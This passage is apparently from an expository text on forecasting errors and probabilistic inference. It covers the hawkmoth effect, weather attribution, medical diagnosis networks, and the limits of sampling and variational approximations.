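The Freshman then opens a casino that takes bets on the population four weeks ahead, when his forecasts still look good. He divides the range into 32 slots and pays out at odds that are fair by his own probabilities. Nine gamblers with £1,000 each bet a tenth of their money in every round. They have no information that he lacks. One bets only on slots the Freshman gives a probability above 1/2, the next on those between 1/4 and 1/2, and so on. After 2,500 rounds, seven of the nine have at least ten times what they started with, and the other two are broke. Frigg and colleagues then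 simulated 2,048 such casinos, each starting with £1 million. Most failed within a few rounds, and none survived beyond about 40.

Small errors are so expensive because the average return on a bet depends on the ratio of the true probability to the forecast. If the Freshman gives a slot a probability of p and its true probability is q, a £1 bet on it returns q/p pounds on average. If he puts a slot at 1 in 100 and it really comes up 1 time in 20, the bet returns £5 on average, even though the difference between 0.01 and 0.05 is barely visible on a graph of the two forecasts.

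### How common is the problem?

Erica Thompson named this sensitivity to the equations the hawkmoth effect, by analogy with the butterfly effect of chaos. Frigg and colleagues think it probably affects nonlinear models in general, and they appeal to the mathematics of structural stability. A system is structurally stable if a small enough change to its equations changes its paths only slightly, and the mathematician Stephen Smale proved in 1966 that some systems are not even close to a stable one. Frigg and colleagues admit that they have only plausibility arguments, not a rigorous proof, but conclude that anyone who forecasts with a nonlinear model should have to show that it is stable.

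Nabergall, Navas and Winsberg (2018), in *An Antidote for Hawkmoths*, reply that a lack of structural stability is a much weaker property than chaos. In a chaotic system, nearly all neighbouring states end up far apart. A system lacks structural stability if, however small a change to its equations we allow, at least one changed version behaves in a qualitatively different way. The other versions might all give nearly the same forecasts. The solar system is structurally unstable, yet astronomers predict it very well. The usual definition of structural stability covers only one-to-one maps, so it doesn't apply to the logistic map.

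Nabergall and colleagues also reject the claim that the Freshman's model is close to the truth. A maximum error of 0.005 after one step is easy to achieve, because one can add any bounded function to a model and still pass the test if the function's weight is small enough. Some of the resulting models will stay close to the original for a long time and others will soon diverge. To learn how often forecasters face the Freshman's problem, we would need to know which errors they tend to make. Nabergall and colleagues add that the group that made this claim used a slightly different true rule in another paper and again reported an error of 0.005, when the correct figure was 0.04.

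On the general claim, I think the reply succeeds: an extreme example and a theorem about what is possible don't show what is typical.

But the weakness of the one-step test also supports Frigg and colleagues, because checking only that a model predicts next week well gives a modeller little evidence about week eight. Nabergall and colleagues accept that errors in the equations often spoil weather forecasts sooner than chaos does. Seven to ten days before Hurricane Sandy struck in 2012, a European model correctly predicted that it would reach New York, while an American one predicted that it would head out to sea. Nabergall and colleagues want to judge such cases one at a time, on the evidence.

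That is reasonable where forecasters can compare many past forecasts with what happened. The Freshman could have discovered his error from a few months of records. He could then have added a random term to every step to allow for faults in the equation, a standard method that Berliner describes. With random errors of about 0.005 a week, his eight-week forecast would have spread across most of the range, which is vague but wouldn't have ruined him. For conditions that have no precedent, such as a much warmer climate, there are no past forecasts to check, and the warning from Frigg and colleagues has more force.

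Predicted long-run frequencies can also stay accurate despite an error that ruins a particular forecast. In the pond, the two apprentices' forecasts became more alike again after 16 and 32 weeks, as both approached the long-run distribution of the logistic map. This may not happen with other models.

### Did warming cause the heatwave?

Weather attribution depends on such long-run frequencies. After a heatwave or a flood, people ask whether global warming caused it. Researchers compare how often such events happen in climates with and without the warming, because nobody can rerun the atmosphere without it to see whether the same heatwave would occur on the same day.

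The logistic map shows why the comparison makes sense. Nudging x by a millionth completely changes its value 20 steps later, but it doesn't change how often x is high. Changing the 4 in the formula to 3.9 does. With 4, x is above 0.98 about 9 per cent of the time, but with 3.9 it can never be above 0.975. Warming is like changing the formula, and the flap of a butterfly's wings is like nudging x.

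Suppose a heatwave of a given severity has a 10 per cent chance each summer in today's climate and would have had a 2 per cent chance without warming (both figures are invented). Warming makes the heatwave five times as likely, and the excess risk ratio is 1 − 0.02/0.10, or 0.8. This is the lower bound on the probability of necessity, the chance that this summer's heatwave would not have happened without the warming.

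Chaos makes the true probability of necessity higher but less useful. If the weather would have been completely different without warming, the chance of a heatwave this summer would have been 2 per cent regardless of what actually happened, so warming's probability of necessity is 0.98. The same reasoning applies to a butterfly that flapped its wings years ago. Without the flap, this summer's weather would also have been completely different, with a 10 per cent chance of a heatwave, so the flap's probability of necessity is 0.90. But its excess risk ratio is zero, because it made heatwaves no more common. The excess risk ratio therefore separates warming from the butterfly much better than the probability of necessity does.

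The result depends on how well the models estimate the chance of rare events. If the chance without warming were 0.5 per cent instead of 2, warming would have made the event 20 times as likely, not five. Researchers can check a model of today's climate against recent records, but they have only older, sparser records for a cooler climate. They also have to define the event, and a narrow definition chosen to fit what has just happened can exaggerate how unusual it was.

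The storyline approach takes the weather pattern as given, for example a mass of high pressure that stayed over a region for a week, and estimates only how much heat the warming added. Its supporters point out that models predict temperature and moisture more reliably than they predict how warming changes the winds. If a model is wrong about how often high pressure stalls, its estimate of the overall risk will be wrong too, but its estimate of the extra heat may still be good.

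The two approaches can give different answers about the same event. If a heatwave requires the stalled pattern, then

overall risk ratio = ratio for the pattern × ratio for the heatwave, given the pattern

Suppose that warming raises the chance of a heatwave during a stalled pattern from 5 to 20 per cent, so the second ratio is 4. If the pattern is as common as before, the overall risk is also four times as high. But if warming has made the pattern only a quarter as common, the overall risk hasn't changed. A storyline study would still correctly report that warming made this heatwave hotter, but it would not show whether to expect more heatwaves, which an insurer needs to know to set next year's premiums.

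## When exact updating costs too much

The burglar alarm's two causes gave only four combinations, but n causes give 2ⁿ, which soon becomes too many to work through. Researchers at Stanford met this problem when they built QMR-DT, a network for diagnosing patients in internal medicine. It covers about 600 diseases and 4,000 findings, such as symptoms and test results. A patient could have any combination of the diseases, and 600 diseases give 2⁶⁰⁰ combinations, or about 4 × 10¹⁸⁰.

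The network itself is easy to write down. According to *Problem Formulation as the Reduction of a Decision Model* (2013), one version had 534 diseases, 4,040 findings and 40,740 arrows between them. With noisy-OR, each arrow needs only one number.

### A shortcut for absent findings

Heckerman (2013), in *A Tractable Inference Algorithm for Diagnosing Multiple Diseases*, describes a much faster exact method called Quickscore, which dates from 1989. It starts with the findings that are absent. Under noisy-OR, a finding is absent only if every disease present fails to produce it. If the diseases are independent, the probability of this is a product with one factor for each disease. For the burglar alarm, with the leak as an extra factor, it is

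P(silence) = 0.999 × (0.99 + 0.01 × 0.1) × (0.98 + 0.02 × 0.7) = 0.984069

Each bracket adds the chance that a cause is absent to the chance that it is present but fails to produce the event. Subtracting the product of the brackets from 1 gives 0.015931 for the alarm, the same as adding up the four combinations. With 600 causes, the product would have about 600 factors, while the table would have 4 × 10¹⁸⁰ rows. Further absent findings only put more failure probabilities inside the brackets.

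Findings that are present are harder. For two of them, A and B,

P(A and B present) = 1 − P(A absent) − P(B absent) + P(both absent)

Each term is easy to calculate, but every additional positive finding doubles the number of terms. The computing time is proportional to the number of diseases, times the number of negative findings, times 2 to the power of the number of positive findings. With nine positive findings, there are 512 terms, which usually took less than a minute to calculate on a Macintosh II, a 1980s desktop computer.

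Difficult patients have many more positive findings. In *Variational Probabilistic Inference and the QMR-DT Network*, Jaakkola and Jordan (2011) studied 48 hard cases with a median of 36 positive findings. Quickscore would need about 69 billion terms for a case with 36, and they estimated that it would take an average of 50 years per case on their computers. A computer a thousand times faster could handle only about ten more positive findings in the same time.

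Doctors are also more likely to record positive findings, which take more computation to process than negative ones. *Recognition Networks for Approximate Inference in BN20 Networks* (2013) estimates that a fully examined patient would have at least ten times as many negative findings as positive ones, but published cases list similar numbers of each. This is the same selection problem as before. If doctors usually leave out a finding because it is absent, treating it as unknown discards evidence that takes little computation to use.

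### What the hardness results prove

Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference in networks of this general kind is NP-hard. This means that a fast method that worked for every network would also give a fast method for a large family of difficult problems. A method is fast in this sense if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Most computer scientists believe that no fast method works for every network, though nobody has proved it.

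One of those difficult problems is deciding whether any assignment of true and false makes a logical formula true. Kwisthout's *The Parameterized Complexity of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Networks* uses the example "neither A nor B, and not C". If three fair coins decide whether A, B and C are true, the formula is true in one case out of eight, and exact inference on a small network representing the coins and the formula gives it a probability of 1/8. For any formula, this probability is above zero exactly when some assignment makes the formula true, so a fast method of inference would solve every problem of this type quickly.

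Approximating a probability can also be hard. Always answering 0.5 guarantees an error of at most 0.5, but Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that guaranteeing any smaller maximum error is NP-hard for probabilities conditioned on evidence, even when only one variable is observed.

When we have no evidence to account for, we can easily approximate the network's probabilities by simulating it many times and counting the outcomes. The simplest way to account for evidence is to discard every simulation that doesn't match it. If the evidence is that the alarm sounded, we need about 63 simulated days for each one we can use, because the alarm sounds on only 1.6 per cent of them. If the evidence has a probability of one in a billion billion, we will probably never get a match.

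These theorems rule out one fast method that works for every network, but many particular networks are easy. Exact inference is fast mainly when a network has low treewidth, which roughly means that the calculation never has to consider many variables together. In a chain where each variable depends only on the one before, computing time grows in proportion to the chain's length. In the hard QMR-DT cases, however, the largest group of variables to consider together had a median size of about 150, which would require a table with more than 10⁴⁵ entries. Quickscore avoids such tables by using the special form of noisy-OR.

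Simulating cases and discarding those that don't match the evidence gives a fast approximation if the evidence isn't too improbable. In 1997, Dagum and Luby found another fast approximation method for networks that have few observations and in which no combination of causes changes a probability by more than a modest factor.

### Sampling that misses an explanation

Markov chain Monte Carlo, the most common sampling method, moves from one combination of causes to another and counts how often it visits each. At every step it proposes a small change, such as adding or removing one cause. It always accepts a change to a more probable combination. If the new combination is less probable, it accepts the change with a probability equal to the new combination's probability divided by the current one's. Because the method uses only ratios, it doesn't require adding up the probabilities of all the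 combinations.

The sampler can get stuck, though. Suppose a burglary and an earthquake each have a prior of one in a million, there is no leak, and the strengths are still 0.9 and 0.3. After an alarm, the probability is 0.75 for a burglary and 0.25 for an earthquake. A sampler that starts with a burglary cannot remove it, because nothing would then explain the alarm. It has to add an earthquake first, and it accepts that change only about once in a million attempts. After 20,000 steps, its estimate of the probability of a burglary would probably be 1 instead of 0.75.

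Running several samplers helps only if some of them start in different regions. Matsui Smola (2026), in *MCMC Can See Can't See*, started four samplers in one of two equally probable clusters, and none reached the other. The usual checks found nothing wrong. One of them, called R-hat, compares the variation between samplers with the variation within each, and should be below 1.01. It never exceeded 1.0023 in 30 repetitions, because the samplers had all explored the same half of the distribution and their results matched. Matsui Smola also proved that no finite list of such checks can guarantee that a sampler has converged.

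When samplers disagree, the pattern can be informative. Gu, Lakatos and Hamis (2026), in *The MCMC convergence graph*, calculate R-hat for every pair of samplers and link the pairs that agree. Two separate groups suggest two clusters of explanations, while a sampler with no links may have found a third cluster or may have failed. If there are four clusters and eight samplers land in them at random, on average about one sampler will be alone in its cluster. The size of a group depends on where the samplers started, so it doesn't show how probable the cluster is.

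Checking a sampler against separately calculated limits can reveal more. Jaakkola and Jordan ran a different kind of sampler twice on each hard QMR-DT case, with 400,000 samples each time, and the two runs often gave very different answers. They had also calculated upper and lower limits for the probability of each patient's findings. In 24 of the 48 cases, the estimates from both runs fell roughly within these limits, and in those cases their diagnoses agreed closely.

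### Particle filters that collapse

A particle filter represents a probability distribution as a set of weighted points and updates the weights using Bayes' rule, as the Air France team did with its 75,000 possible crash sites. That worked because a crash site has only two coordinates. With many more unknowns and readings, nearly all the weight can end up on one point.

Suppose that one point misses each of 400 readings by 0.2 of the typical error, and another misses each by 0.3. Both fit very well. But if the errors are normally distributed, the likelihood ratio is exp(400 × (0.3² − 0.2²)/2), or about 22,000 to 1 in favor of the first, so the second point loses almost all its weight. A huge number of other states may fit as well as the first point, yet the filter now represents none of them.

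*Obstacles to high-dimensional particle filtering* (2008) reports that a simple problem with 200 independent unknowns needed at least 10¹¹ points. The number required grows exponentially with how much the log likelihood varies from point to point, so more precise evidence makes the problem worse. Even a few readings can cause it. *Massively Parallel Implicit Equal-Weights Particle Filter for Ocean Drift Trajectory Forecasting* (2019) describes a test with 100 simulated ocean states, in which observing one drifting object left about nine states with more than 1 per cent of the weight each, and observing two objects left only two such states.

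This failure is easy to detect by dividing 1 by the sum of the squared weights. The result is the effective number of points, which is 100 for 100 equal weights but about 1 if a single point has 98 per cent of the weight. Weather forecasters often use ensemble Kalman filters instead of particle filters, because they move the points towards the readings and keep their weights equal. As *Machine Learning for Inverse Problems and Data Assimilation* (2024) points out, particle filters provably converge on the right answer as points are added, but there is no such proof for ensemble Kalman filters unless the system is linear and the errors are normally distributed.

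### Treating connected causes as separate

Variational methods replace the exact posterior with the closest distribution of a simpler kind, often one in which all the causes are independent. They search for the few numbers that define this distribution, which avoids summing over every combination of causes.

After the alarm, the exact probabilities were 0.565 for a burglary and 0.385 for an earthquake, with only 0.012 for both. If we kept the separate probabilities for each cause but treated the causes as independent, the probability of both would be 0.565 × 0.385, or 0.22, which is far too high. The usual variational method strongly penalises giving probability to combinations that are very unlikely under the exact posterior. Its best answer here is 0.88 for a burglary and 0.04 for an earthquake, which nearly drops one of two good explanations. If the search starts near a solution that favours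 the earthquake, it can settle on 0.10 for a burglary and 0.78 for an earthquake instead.

For quantities that vary continuously, the same method tends to understate the uncertainty about each one. Suppose a meter shows the total water leaking from two pipes, but not how much each is losing. The householder's uncertainty about each pipe's loss has a standard deviation of 1 litre, and the two losses have a correlation of −0.9, since a bigger leak in one means a smaller leak in the other. The variational answer gives each loss a standard deviation of only 0.44 litres, which is how uncertain the householder would be about one pipe if they already knew the loss from the other.

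Margossian, Pillaud-Vivien and Saul (2024), in *Variational Inference for Uncertainty Quantification*, prove that when the unknowns are correlated, an approximation that treats them as independent can get at most one of three standard measures of uncertainty right. The approximation sometimes overstates uncertainty. The total loss from the two pipes has a true standard deviation of 0.45 litres, but the approximation gives 0.62. It can also be underconfident about what will happen next, even when it is overconfident about the causes. Odgers, Riegler and colleagues (2026), in *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance*, show that in linear regression with a standard prior, the method overstates the average uncertainty of predictions for cases like those in the data.

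One way to detect these errors is to simulate data from known causes, run the approximation on the simulated data, and check whether the true values fall within its intervals as often as the stated probabilities imply. *Yes, but Did It Work?* (2018) develops a test of this kind for variational methods. An approximation can do well on average and still fail on the data actually observed, so *Posterior SBC* (2025) focuses the test on values that are plausible given those data.

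A more careful variational method worked well on QMR-DT. Jaakkola and Jordan treated some positive findings exactly and approximated the rest. In the four hard cases that Quickscore could solve, the exact calculation took 27 seconds on average and the approximation took 0.11 seconds. The 20 most probable diseases were among the top 23 on the approximate list.

### Keeping only the leading causes

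Another approach is to consider only combinations with a few causes. With 600 diseases, there are about 36 million combinations of three or fewer, which a computer can easily check. This works if most patients have few diseases. But the hard QMR-DT cases generally involve several, and the posterior probability may not drop sharply for combinations of more than three.

The upper limit on the catch-all's posterior probability also applies to the discarded combinations, but dozens of positive findings may be so improbable together that the limit is too high to be useful.

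Keeping only the most probable combination is riskier still. Suppose that after all the evidence, each of 20 independent faults has a probability of 0.1. The most probable combination is no faults, but its probability is only 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12, so there is an 88 per cent chance that at least one fault is present.

### Models designed or trained for speed

Some researchers avoid the problem by choosing models that are easy to calculate with. Peharz (2026), in *Probabilistic Circuits as Reasoning Machines in Artificial Intelligence (Part I)*, describes models built only from sums and products, under strict rules. For example, the parts of a product must concern different variables, and the parts of a sum must concern the same ones. The cellar calculation has this form. It adds up a term for each of the three sources of water, and each term multiplies the likelihoods of the puddle and the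 gauge reading. If nobody has read the gauge, we replace its likelihood with 1 and do the same calculation.

Larger circuits keep this advantage, so they can answer many kinds of question exactly in one or a few passes. Turning an arbitrary network into a circuit can produce one far too large to use, so this is consistent with the hardness results. To get exact answers, the modeller may have to accept a circuit that describes the world less accurately.

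Other methods do most of the calculation in advance. In *PRIM*, Lohse, Dhir and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network on simulated systems in which they had introduced faults. Given measurements from a real system before and during a failure, the network scores every variable as a possible root cause in a single pass, without a causal diagram. It handles up to 100 variables. In tests that included realistic data from computing and manufacturing, it was competitive with other methods that need no diagram.

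Lohse and colleagues say that the simulated systems and faults must resemble the real ones. The scores also always add up to 1 across the measured variables, so if nobody measured the real cause, the network will still attribute the fault to the variables it has, just as the householder who forgot the boiler blamed the rain and the pipe.

### Are good shortcuts approximately Bayesian?

People can't do most of these calculations in their heads, yet they often make sensible decisions about causes. The cognitive scientists Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths explain this with an idea they call resource rationality. A good mental strategy makes the best use of limited time and effort, so a rough approximation to Bayes' rule can be more rational than an exact answer that takes too much of either.

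Suppose a mechanic earns 100 for repairing the right one of two parts. The first part was at fault in 70 per cent of past cases with these symptoms. The mechanic can recall past cases at random, and each recollection takes time worth 2. Copying the repair from one remembered case is right 58 per cent of the time, which earns an average of 56 after subtracting the value of the time. Recalling three cases and following the majority is right 61 per cent of the time but earns an average of 55. Working out the exact probabilities would be right 70 per cent of the time, so it is better than copying one case only if it takes time worth less than 14.

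In *Bayesian Intractability is not an Ailment that Approximation Can Cure*, the computer scientist Johan Kwisthout and his colleagues Wareham and van Rooij dispute many psychologists' assumption that the mind can approximate Bayesian calculations efficiently even when exact ones are impossible. Finding the most probable combination of causes is NP-hard, and so is finding one that is nearly as probable. When an approximation runs fast and works well in a demonstration, that is because the problems in the demonstration were easy.

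This is a strong objection to saying "the mind approximates" without saying for which problems, but it doesn't show that the mechanic's shortcut is bad. Kwisthout and colleagues see great potential in Bayesian models of the mind, and they recommend stating which restrictions make a task manageable, such as low treewidth. Resource rationality also has a gap, because working out which shortcut is best may be harder than solving the original problem. In that case, a person would have to learn good shortcuts from experience or inherit them.

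In *Can Bayesian models of cognition show that we are epistemically rational*, the philosopher Arnon Levy (2023) denies that the mind's shortcuts approximate Bayesian rationality in any reasonable sense of "approximate". Levy allows that asking what is rational within limited resources may be a sound method for psychologists.

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer goes further and argues that simple rules can beat elaborate calculations, even when the calculations take no effort. His claim concerns what Savage would have called large worlds, where nobody can list every possibility or know the right probabilities.

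An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Across many models of car, the fuel pump causes 40 per cent of stalls on average, and the rate varies between models with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. A mechanic has seen four stalled cars of one model and wants to estimate that model's rate. Using only those four cars gives a typical error of 24 points. Ignoring them and answering 40 per cent gives a typical error of 10. Bayes' rule with the correct prior does slightly better, at 9. But a Bayesian who wrongly thinks the standard deviation is 30 points gives too much weight to the four cars and has a typical error of 17.

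The simple rule therefore does better than Bayes' rule when the prior is bad, but not when it is good. Gigerenzer's argument is strongest where people cannot find out which kind of prior they have. A mechanic with records from hundreds of models could estimate how much the rates vary, and would then have little reason to ignore the four cars.
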